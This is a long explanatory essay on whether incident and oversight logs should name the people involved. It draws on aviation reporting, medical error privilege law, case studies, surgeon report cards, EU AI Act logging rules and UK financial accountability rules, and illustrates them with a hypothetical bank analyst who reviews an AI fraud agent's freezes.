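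The airline can still control who can link the data to the crew. Typically, analysts see the flight data without the pilots' names, and only a gatekeeper can find out who was flying. The gatekeeper is often a pilot whom both the airline and the pilots' union accept.

Suppose the software flags a steep, fast approach. The gatekeeper calls the captain, who explains that a controller kept the plane high longer than usual because of other traffic. The gatekeeper passes on the explanation without the captain's name. If several crews describe the same problem, the airline can raise it with air traffic control without the chief pilot learning who they were.

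This works only if both sides trust the gatekeeper and the airline also restricts access to the staff schedule, which would reveal the crew.

### What this means for an intervention log

An intervention log is more like flight data than a report to NASA, because the bank's software records every freeze whether or not Pritchard wants it to. Her own account of the decision is closer to a voluntary report. Even if the bank orders her to fill in a box, it can't make her describe her doubts.

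The damage from naming Pritchard could therefore be hard to see. The software would keep producing log entries, so their number wouldn't fall by half as Danish reports did. But she might type "Fits fraud pattern" every time and never mention that she felt rushed or wanted to see notes from the branch. The bank would then know less about why its reviewers make mistakes, even though its log was complete.

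The bank could use a gatekeeper to get better explanations. A manager who saw several bad freezes under the code R-0417 could ask a trusted person outside the fraud department to contact the analyst, Pritchard. She could explain that she never saw the branch's note. The gatekeeper could tell the product designer without naming her, and the manager would learn what to fix. With agreed grounds for revealing names, like Naviair's, the bank could still act if the gatekeeper found that an analyst had approved freezes without reading them while watching films.

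If the bank promised only not to use an analyst's report against them, that would mean little when the log already shows the same mistake. The FAA's waiver deals with this problem because it can apply even when the agency learns about a violation from another source. The bank could likewise promise not to punish an inadvertent error that an analyst reports promptly, even if an audit of the log would have found it.

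But analysts can report only the mistakes they know about. A pilot who drops below a safe altitude may realise it within seconds, while Pritchard might never learn that the transfers were for a funeral. The bank would have to tell analysts when their decisions turn out to be wrong. EUROCONTROL describes a Portuguese procedure that goes further by letting controllers involved in an incident see the recordings and join the investigation team. The controllers sign to show whether they agree with the team's findings, and they keep their full pay.

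Aviation gives less support for hiding names after a decision has harmed someone. NASA passes accident reports to the authorities with the names attached, and Denmark's immunity doesn't cover accidents. Pritchard's freeze had already left a customer unable to pay for a funeral. Most of NASA's reports are more like one from an analyst who almost approved the freeze but phoned the branch first. Her report could reveal the missing note before anyone was harmed, and the bank would have little reason to tell her manager who she was.

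The bank may also be the wrong organisation to receive such accounts. NASA's *ASRS* paper warns that fear of legal liability can distort what people tell a company-run system, and that the company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Even an honest company may not share what it learns. If several banks use the same freeze agent and one discovers that it mishandles family transfers but doesn't tell the others, they will be as unaware of the problem as TWA was in 1974.

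## What does medicine show about naming and candour?

A hospital that asks its staff to describe their mistakes faces a harsher version of the bank's problem, because an injured patient may sue and a frank account could be the best evidence against the person who wrote it. American law deals with this by treating two kinds of record differently. Courts can use the patient's chart, which identifies who did what, but reports and analysis that the hospital prepares for learning can be kept out of court.

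### The chart and the learning file

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the person responsible for a service must authenticate the chart entry for it and include the date and time. The hospital may release the original record only under the law, a court order or a subpoena, so a patient's lawyer can usually get it. The names also help with care, since a nurse may need to ask the previous nurse about a dose.

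The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a second kind of record. Hospitals can send reports of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects them from several hospitals and looks for patterns. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code calls the protected material "patient safety work product". A document normally qualifies if the hospital prepared it for such an organisation and sent it there, and if doing so could improve care. Deliberations within the hospital's own system for collecting and analysing these reports also qualify.

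The protection is a privilege, so courts can't normally order anyone to hand the material over. Patients can't use it as evidence in a lawsuit, licensing boards can't use it to discipline a doctor, and journalists can't get it through freedom of information laws. Someone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider faces a penalty, which the Act set at up to $10,000 each time.

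Employers may not fire someone or deny them promotion for reporting in good faith. This rule doesn't stop a hospital from disciplining that person for making the mistake they reported, if it knows about the mistake from the chart.

The privilege also has an exception for crimes. A judge can release the material to a criminal court after checking privately that it contains evidence of a criminal act, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. A nurse who was prosecuted, as RaDonda Vaught was, therefore couldn't fully rely on the privilege.

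The hardest question is which documents qualify, because the same facts can appear in both kinds of record. The US health department (HHS) tried to settle this in its 2016 guidance, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. In the guidance's examples, whether a document qualifies depends on why the hospital wrote it.

| Information | No privilege if the hospital prepared it for | Possible privilege if the hospital prepared it only for a patient safety organisation, for example to |
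|---|---|---|
| Staff present at an incident | Its ordinary rota | Study staffing levels in medication errors |
| Written witness accounts | Handling legal claims | Search the stories for contributing causes |
| Equipment faults | Maintenance | Compare them with rare faults elsewhere |
| A patient's allergic reaction | The chart | Check whether staff followed a new procedure |

A hospital can't hide a chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. And even if a nurse's written account is privileged, the nurse can still testify about what happened, because the privilege covers only the document.

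The bank's log entry resembles the chart, because the bank needs it to run the business. Pritchard's later explanation would belong in the learning file. But the 2005 Act covers only health care, so the bank couldn't use it to promise her that a court would never see her explanation.

### How courts have drawn the line

In May 2022 Marietta Jones fell on her way to the bathroom at a Kentucky hospital and broke her hip. Her illness had left her confused, so she couldn't remember the fall, and her chart didn't explain how it had happened. When she sued, the hospital refused to hand over an eight-page incident report, which staff had completed on the day she fell, and a 40-page analysis of the fall's causes.

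The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky protected the whole analysis, including the facts in it, but gave Jones the incident report. State rules required the hospital to track incidents, and its own policy required nurses to report a fall before the end of their shift, so the report would have existed without the 2005 Act. Jones could look for any other facts by questioning the staff.

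A Kentucky nurse who has to report a fall that evening should therefore assume that the patient's lawyer may read the report. The hospital can more easily protect what she tells colleagues when they analyse the fall later. If a law required the bank to log every account freeze, a court could obtain Pritchard's log entry under a similar rule, however the bank labelled it.

A confidentiality label didn't protect a safety report in *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (2026). Richard Adams, a nursing assistant on a psychiatric unit, said his hospital had fired him for reporting unsafe conditions. He asked for a copy of his own safety report, and the hospital claimed that it was privileged. The form's standard wording described it as confidential quality assurance material. The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, ordered the hospital to hand the report over because it hadn't shown that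 anyone had sent this particular report to a patient safety organisation.

Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out a weakness in this reasoning. The hospital had relied on the privilege for deliberations and analysis, which applies even if the hospital sends nothing to an outside body. A hospital that argues this point better might win in a later case.

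Other judges have read the privilege more broadly. A trial judge in Florida ordered a medical group, BayCare, to disclose files because it used them for more than one purpose. The federal appeal court disagreed, finding that the Act does not require material showing a hospital's deliberations to serve only one purpose, according to Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections*. The trial judge then reconsidered and upheld the privilege, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

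The person who wanted the Florida files was suing over the loss of a job, as Adams was. Lawmakers created the privilege so that staff could speak freely, but often the employer invokes it. If the bank had a similar privilege and dismissed Pritchard, she might not be able to get the analysis that blamed her screen for the freeze.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

A privilege is of little use if nobody reports anything. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a small survey at one institution, found that 26 of 39 surgeons felt that filing an incident report meant writing up the person instead of the problem. Hospitals have tried to fix this by letting people report anonymously.

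In *Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients* (2007), Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues tested anonymous error reporting in two units of a Seattle children's hospital. For three months in 2003, doctors and nurses could report errors by clicking an icon and typing what had happened. The researchers compared these reports with ordinary incident reports from the same months of the previous four years.

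Staff reported 2.41 errors per 100 patient-days with the new anonymous system and 2.40 with the old one. But about a third of the old reports concerned mislabelled laboratory specimens, which the hospital had been urging staff to record. Without those, the old rate was 1.56, so the anonymous system produced 54% more reports. The share of reports that described near misses, where somebody caught the error before it reached the patient, doubled from 12.6% to 25.2%.

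Leaving out the specimen reports is reasonable, since laboratory workers filed most of them as part of a campaign. However, the hospital also trained its staff to use the new system and told them why reporting mattered, so anonymity may explain only part of the increase in reporting. Three months is also too short to tell whether the increase lasted.

The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can ask the reporter a question. In *Event Reporting to a Primary Care Patient Safety Reporting System*, Fernald, Pace and colleagues (2004) measured what is lost as a result, although they studied family doctors' practices instead of hospitals. Staff at 33 practices in Colorado could report anonymously or give a name and telephone number. A researcher then tried to interview those who gave their details, which the system deleted within ten days.

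| | Anonymous | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the team could classify | 209 | 399 |
| Unclear who took part in the event | 27% | 15% |
| At least one important detail missing | 67% | 55% |

The confidential column includes people whom the researchers never interviewed. Among those they did interview, only 50% of reports lacked a detail. The two groups described similar amounts of harm, so anonymous reports may be good enough for noticing a problem, but they are worse for working out its cause.

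People chose how to report, so part of the gap may reflect differences between those who chose each method. Practices also received $50 for each completed interview, which gave them a reason to encourage confidential reports. About 84% of reports from nursing staff were confidential, compared with 55% of those from doctors and other senior clinicians. Junior staff were, perhaps unexpectedly, more willing than senior staff to leave a telephone number with an outsider who had no power over them.

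Some departments don't let staff report incidents anonymously. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a cancer treatment service that decided against anonymous reports because investigators might need more details, and because offering anonymity could suggest to staff that they had something to fear. An anonymous report can also still reveal who wrote it. In *Developing the ‘gripes’ tool for junior doctors to report concerns*, junior doctors said that a report about a ward with only one junior doctor would be easy to trace.

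People may want a promise about how the hospital will use their name more than they want it hidden. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, a 2026 survey about nurses' own accidents with needles and blood, 58.6% said anonymous or confidential reporting would encourage them to report, 57.3% chose an assurance that reports wouldn't affect their appraisal, and 55.2% wanted to hear what came of their report. An anonymous system makes that last request harder to meet because it can't reply to the person who reported.

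### Names in case conferences

Hospitals also discuss errors face to face at morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors go through cases that went badly, sometimes in front of the colleagues who handled them. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,002 trainee emergency doctors at 33 American programmes, only some of which kept the treating doctors anonymous.

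Only 3.9% of trainees whose conferences were anonymous agreed that the meetings felt punitive, compared with 12.2% of the others. The anonymous group was also somewhat more likely to find that discussion focused on faults in the system (82% against 75%). But about 69% of both groups felt comfortable submitting their own cases. Hiding names seems to have made the meetings more pleasant without making trainees more willing to volunteer their mistakes.

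The programmes weren't a random sample, and those that keep names out may differ in other ways. The trainees' comments help explain the mixed result. One disliked sitting in silence while colleagues guessed at their reasons, unable to explain without revealing that the case was theirs. Another noticed that when the doctor involved spoke up, others stopped commenting honestly. If the bank discussed Pritchard's freeze at a meeting, it could ask her beforehand whether she wanted to explain it, and let the group discuss the case before she spoke.

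### Denmark and England

Since 2004, Denmark has had a law for hospitals similar to the one for its pilots. Staff must report adverse events, and they may not face discipline from an employer, action by the health authorities or criminal punishment as a result. The American approach instead concentrates on keeping documents out of court. Danish reports rose from nearly 6,000 in the first year to more than 100,000 annually, but Denmark had meanwhile extended the system to family doctors, pharmacies, care homes and patients, so the growth is weak evidence of greater candour.

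England collects reports through a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which fully replaced an older one in 2024. The service exists for learning, and staff are supposed to leave names out of their descriptions. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) noted that government regulators also used the older service's reports to assess how safe each hospital was. Frank reporting could therefore count against a hospital, as it can against an airline.

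In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey in England, more than 80% of staff agreed that their organisation encouraged them to report errors, but only about 60% agreed that it treated the people involved in errors fairly. The NHS has no privilege like the American one. Parliament gave strong legal protection to evidence collected by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, a separate body that investigates selected safety problems, but that protection doesn't cover a doctor's ordinary notes about a mistake.

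### The Bawa-Garba case

Those notes became the subject of a national argument in 2018. Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician in Leicester when a six-year-old patient, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in 2011. She had failed to recognise how ill he was, and in 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The hospital had also failed to support her properly that day. According to New Law Journal, Jack's blood results were late, the unit was busy and couldn't limit admissions, and no consultant was on duty.

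In January 2018 the doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register. The Court of Appeal reversed this in August. By then many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her own written reflections to convict her. British trainees have to write about what they have learned from difficult cases, usually in an electronic portfolio. If that belief were true, any trainee's reflections could help send them to prison.

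The accounts conflict partly because they concern two documents, the first of which is her portfolio. Medical Protection (2018), the organisation that defended her, insisted that the portfolio was not part of the evidence and that the court considered reflections irrelevant to the facts. Medical Protection had an interest in calming its members, but the prosecuting barrister, Andrew Thomas, also told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that the reflection document "did not feature at all" in the trial. They were on opposing sides, so it is unlikely that both are wrong about this.

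The second document was a training form, which Bawa-Garba's consultant filled in after talking to her about the case in the hospital canteen. The consultant's notes then went into the hospital's investigation of Jack's death, and the consultant later became a prosecution witness. The Royal College of Physicians' *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era* (2018) is a blog post by someone who had obtained the form and helped the *BMJ* with its first story about it.

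NHS England's *ROAN information sheet 12* confirms that the unsigned form was attached to the consultant's evidence, but adds that the jury did not consider it. Pulse reported that the trial evidence included some reflections from outside the portfolio, and that their influence on the verdict was unclear. The portfolio therefore played no part in the conviction, and there is no good evidence that the form affected the jury.

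Doctors had worried about what they wrote themselves, but the document that was passed on was someone else's summary of what Bawa-Garba had said. A bank that appoints a gatekeeper to talk to analysts about their mistakes would have to decide what happens to both the gatekeeper's notes and the analysts' own statements.

### Did doctors become less frank?

Many British doctors still believed after the denials that the portfolio had led to her conviction. The GMC and Medical Protection both wanted the law to change. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors’ reflective statements should be legally privileged, General Medical Council says*, Medical Protection asked for legal privilege to cover everything doctors write purely for education and training, including forms that a supervisor completes.

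The Williams review, which the government set up to examine manslaughter cases in health care, recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand reflective notes. But it did not recommend protection from the courts, which disappointed both organisations, according to Your Expert Witness' *Williams review Hunt accepts recommendations*.

All of this is good evidence that doctors were afraid, but much weaker evidence that they wrote less frankly, because it consists mainly of what doctors and their representatives said they feared. A better test would compare portfolio entries from before and after January 2018, using readers who didn't know the dates. Even then, fear might not explain a change, because the GMC later advised doctors to anonymise their notes and concentrate on what they had learned instead of recounting the whole case. Shorter and vaguer entries could show that doctors were following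 that advice.

### Death rates for named surgeons

The reporting studies and the Bawa-Garba case concern people who describe their own or a colleague's error, and who can protect themselves by saying less. In New York, the state itself measured surgeons, and the public could read the results next to their names. Those surgeons couldn't protect themselves by staying silent, but they could turn down dangerous cases.

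New York began collecting data on every heart bypass operation in 1989 and published results for hospitals the following year. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the surgeons' individual figures and published them in December 1991. To be fair to surgeons who took on sicker patients, the state used each patient's age and illnesses to estimate how many deaths to expect. It divided the actual number of deaths by the expected number and multiplied the result by the average death rate.

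Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported a striking improvement.

| | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | Down 21% |
| Expected death rate | 2.62% | 3.54% | Up 35% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | Down 41% |

Around half of the 41% fall depends on patients having been recorded as sicker than before. Some probably were sicker, but hospitals also had a reason to record every illness once the state counted it in their favour. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of New York patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years, which is hard to believe as a real change in how many had the disease.

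Surgeons' names became public only at the end of 1991, so publishing them can't explain earlier improvements unless surgeons were already reacting to the prospect of being named. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) also showed that death rates fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which published no such figures.

*Public Reporting of Surgical Mortality* (Burack, Impellizzeri and colleagues, 1999) surveyed New York's heart surgeons anonymously. Of the 104 who replied, 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of the published mortality figures. Surgeons who disliked the reporting system had a reason to say this, although it is an unflattering admission.

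Studies of patient records give mixed evidence. Omoigui, Miller and colleagues (1996) found that more New Yorkers, and sicker ones, went to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio for surgery after publication began. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) replied with national data on elderly patients. The share of New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass had fallen from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and deaths after surgery had fallen by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. Both findings could be true, since one famous hospital could attract more New Yorkers even as the share leaving the state fell.

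Figures about operations can't show what happened to patients whom surgeons turned away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. It compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published results, with other states. Bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. This is the strongest evidence that surgeons or hospitals became more selective, though it covers only the first few years, when both were still getting used to publication. New York later excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, who are among the most likely to die, from the published figures.

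Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont pooled their results, received their own figures in confidence, learned methods for improving care and visited one another's hospitals. *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality Associated with Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (O'Connor, Plume and colleagues, 1996) reported that deaths fell to 24% below the expected number. The bank could copy this by showing Pritchard her own error rates beside her colleagues' coded ones, and letting her sit with an analyst who catches more bad freezes. She would need time away from the queue to do this.

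## Whom does the law require a record to name?

Suppose the bank operates in France and Britain. The EU's AI Act almost certainly doesn't require its log to name Joan Pritchard. Britain has no equivalent Act, but its financial rules require banks to name the executives responsible for each part of the business.

### The naming rule in the AI Act

*Article 12* of the Act (as published online by the European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. For most of these systems, the logs must help people identify risks, track the system after it is sold and monitor its operation, but the article doesn't list the fields the logs must contain.

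It does list fields for remote biometric identification, for example a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the identification of the people who verified the result

The last item refers to a check in *Article 14*. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The check is there because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to Recital 73 in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

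Police forces and border agencies may skip the two-person check if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act doesn't specify how the naming rule then applies. Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record, so the system's maker would presumably still have to include the field, even if an exempt police force names only one person in it.

Several guides for businesses turn this narrow rule into a general one. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft documentation, lists identifying overseers as a minimum requirement for high-risk systems. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* does much the same and cites Article 12(2), which contains no such requirement. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a research tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance, treats an operator ID as a mandatory field. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent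 logging* is closer to the text, since it explains that Article 12(2) prescribes purposes but no specific fields.

The mistake matters to staff because, if the bank chooses to name its reviewers, EU data protection law requires it to have a good reason and to collect no more data than it needs. A legal duty to name them would give the bank a ready justification. Managers who tell Pritchard that the AI Act leaves them no choice are avoiding the question of whether naming reviewers meets those requirements.

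*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a development team whose new logs showed which client organisation had used the system, but not which person had overseen it. The study counts this as a gap under Article 12(3)(d), though it notes that the rule covers only certain high-risk systems. Closing the gap would have required the team to change how it authenticated users, and might have conflicted with privacy law.

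The bank's freeze agent probably isn't a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. It also includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. If the bank bought a second AI system to search the log for careless analysts, that system could be high-risk. Article 26 would then require the bank to inform Pritchard and her workplace representatives before using it.

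### Does "identification" mean a name?

The Act doesn't define "identification", and the rule doesn't apply yet, so courts haven't had a chance to interpret it. A code probably satisfies the rule if somebody keeps the list linking codes to people.

The EU's general data protection law gives a name and an identification number as examples of what can identify a person. A code also serves the purpose of the two-person check. If the entries for a match read R-0417 and R-0388, an inspector can tell that two people confirmed it, and can look up the codes to find out whether each person had the required training. Two entries reading "officer" wouldn't show that two different people had confirmed the match.

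A cautious lawyer could still object that an inspector who receives only the log can't identify anyone from R-0417. But lawmakers who want a printed name can ask for one, as American rules on drug records do. Under either reading, a code would not meet the requirement if the organisation had destroyed the list matching codes to people.

### Assigning reviewers and keeping logs

Article 26 requires any organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation therefore has to know who its reviewers are. A rota can show that, so the duty doesn't require a name in each log entry.

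The word "support" may help reviewers more than any naming rule. If the freeze agent did count as high-risk, the bank would have trouble showing that it supported a reviewer who had 96 seconds per case and couldn't see the branch's notes.

Practitioners often recommend more identification than the Act requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for evidence of the "named reviewer", that person's authority and the route for escalating a problem. It warns that an organisational chart isn't enough. *Traccia* (2026), a proposed platform for governing AI systems, records reviewers' identities and comments to put Article 14 into practice.

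But Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and a name in a record is weak evidence that they could. Janssen argues that a record can satisfy the duty to keep logs and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. Pritchard's name in the entry wouldn't show that she had the information she needed to reject the freeze.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19*, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, puts the same duty on the system's provider. Six months is short compared with the time people can have to bring a complaint; a British customer, for example, generally has six years from an event to take one about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Under the Act, financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents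 that EU financial law already requires them to keep, which may mean keeping the logs longer.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, weeks before most were due to start, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

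After those dates, a company may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market beforehand, as long as it doesn't change the design. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Some systems may therefore run for years without the logs that the Act requires of new ones.

### Rules that demand more

Other laws already require organisations to identify people who work with sensitive records. The table compares a European rule on police data, American rules on electronic records about drugs and other medical products, and a Californian law on AI-written police reports.

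| Rule | Whom the record must identify | What else it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 of the EU's police data directive | As far as possible, anyone who looked up or disclosed personal data | Date, time and justification |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (United States) | Anyone who signs, by printed name | Date, time and meaning of the signature |
| SB 524 (California) | The officer who prepared the report, and whoever used AI to create it | The AI's first draft and any footage it used |

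The police data directive applies to automated databases whether or not they use AI. Police may use the databases' logs only to check that the processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data secure and intact, and in criminal proceedings. The directive's preamble counts internal disciplinary proceedings as self-monitoring, so a police force could use the log to discipline an officer who looked up his ex-wife. The force would find it harder to justify using the log to rank officers by how quickly they work.

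The American rules in 21 CFR Part 11 require the signer's printed name to appear on every screen or printout of the signed record, so a drug company can't show readers only a code. The company also needs written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign.

Each signature must have a stated meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An intervention log could usefully copy this, because "approved" in Pritchard's entry might mean that she had checked the payments, or only that she had let the freeze go ahead. But the rest of the rule suits a specialist who signs off a batch of medicine after defined tests. It would add a formal declaration to every 96-second decision in Pritchard's queue.

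California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating an AI oversight log. When an officer uses AI to write all or part of a report, the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. This was a change for Axon, which had designed its report-writing tool Draft One not to save original drafts, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in 2025.

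If the AI invented a detail, the draft shows that the officer didn't, but it also shows that the officer left the detail in and vouched for it. The signature makes the officer answer for every fact, even if the shift left little time for checking. The law could therefore create a moral crumple zone, though it also preserves the evidence needed to recognise one.

### What the standards would record

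Technical standards may shape ordinary logs more than these laws do, because engineers build from those standards. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international logging standard lists user IDs among the information to record, "where privacy permits". The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, and it lets each organisation decide who can read, write or delete entries.

The security organisation OWASP has a firmer rule in its AI Security Verification Standard. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes its requirement that, for certain security-critical actions, audit logs capture the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The log could record a user ID or an approver's identity as a code, so a bank could follow either standard without showing Pritchard's name to every reader.

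*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes a log that would also track how people and AI share the work. It would record the transfers of authority and final decisions that ordinary logs miss, each oversight checkpoint, and any attempt to repair a breakdown. It would also compare the AI's declared role with its observed one.

At the bank, the agent's declared role is to propose freezes and the analysts' role is to decide on them. If analysts approve nearly everything within 96 seconds, the agent's observed role may be closer to deciding. An investigator who saw the difference between the declared and observed roles in a log could look beyond Pritchard to her working conditions, though the log wouldn't show who created them. The proposal illustrates its format with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case, so its value in a busy queue is unproven.

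### Naming executives in advance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime starts instead at the top of the organisation. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions that passed through many committees. It began with banks and similar firms in 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities describing the parts of the business they answer for. The bank also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), approve senior managers before they take up their posts, so the regulators know whom to ask when something goes wrong. The "certification" part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the bank itself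 must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

The regime partly addresses Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top, because being in charge isn't enough for a penalty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, or who broke the conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to control the business effectively.

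The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament originally planned to make executives prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea.

What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known. If the manager delegated a task, the FCA also considers whether they chose somebody with the capacity and skill to do it and then supervised the work properly. Capacity would matter a great deal in Pritchard's case.

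The regime has no senior manager role specifically for AI. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for controlling risk. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other executives could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two, so the executive in charge of complaints would also answer for an AI tool that handles complaints.

The firm illustrates the uncertainty with a hypothetical executive who approves an AI tool after successful tests, despite advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days. The outcome is unchanged for 95% of customers, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the executive isn't personally culpable, but considers the question arguable.

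The executive's defence would depend largely on what they did next. At 1,000 cases a day, a 5% failure rate would harm 50 people daily. An executive who learned this after a week and paused the tool would have a much better defence than one who never asked for the figures.

### The enforcement record

Regulators have seldom tested these ideas. In 2018 they issued their first fine under the regime to Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That case was about his own conduct rather than his supervision of a system.

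The case of Carlos Abarca offers more guidance on AI. He was chief information officer of the British bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the project. In particular, TSB hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

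An executive would be taking a similar risk by accepting an AI company's assurance that its freeze agent works without finding out how it performs on family transfers. But Abarca settled, so there was no contested ruling on what "reasonable steps" require. The case also concerned a spectacular failure, and a few wrong freezes per analyst per shift are much less likely to attract a regulator's attention.

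### Parliament's recommendations in 2026

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (House of Commons Treasury Committee, January 2026) concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who is accountable for harm caused by AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain. The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 34% of firms reported that they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% that they partly understood it.

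The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, as FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported. They replied that existing rules already apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 update that explains how the senior managers regime covers AI.

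Meanwhile, the FCA's executive director Sheldon Mills was leading a wider study, which the FCA had launched in January. The FCA published it in July as *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the senior managers regime will remain unchanged. The firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI, and it also expected a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026.

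The regulators have a reasonable case for leaving the rules unchanged. A duty to delegate work to people with the capacity to do it covers Pritchard's queue without mentioning AI. But the committee is right that executives need more detail. A chief operations officer can't tell from the phrase "reasonable steps" whether 96 seconds is long enough to review a freeze, or how often somebody should test that.

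### Who set the quota of 300?

The operations manager set the quota, but neither kind of record has to show this. Pritchard's log entry identifies Pritchard, and the bank's responsibilities map identifies the chief operations officer. The operations manager ranks somewhere between the two and may have announced the quota in an email two years ago.

Suppose the quota used to be 150, which gave analysts 192 seconds per case. The operations manager doubled it after the finance director left two analyst posts unfilled. If the chief operations officer approved the change, the regulator can ask what evidence showed that 96 seconds would be enough. If nobody told the chief operations officer, the regulator can ask why the monthly reports didn't show that the time per case had halved. The finance director may also be a senior manager, so the two executives could blame each other.

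The regime could even make Pritchard's position worse. An executive who may have to show that they controlled the business will want evidence, and a log in which a named person approved every freeze looks reassuring. Pritchard is also subject to conduct rules, which cover most bank staff and require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. If the bank disciplined her for breaking one, it would have to notify the regulator, so her identity could matter outside the fraud department even if the log contained only R-0417.

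The bank could keep a separate record for decisions about working conditions and give each change a version number, as it does for the freeze agent.

| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Setting | Review quota, version 3 |
| Change | From 150 to 300 cases per shift |
| Time per case | 96 seconds, previously 192 |
| Proposed by | Operations manager, by name |
| Approved by | Chief operations officer, by name |
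| Reason | Two analyst posts unfilled |
| Test of review quality | None |

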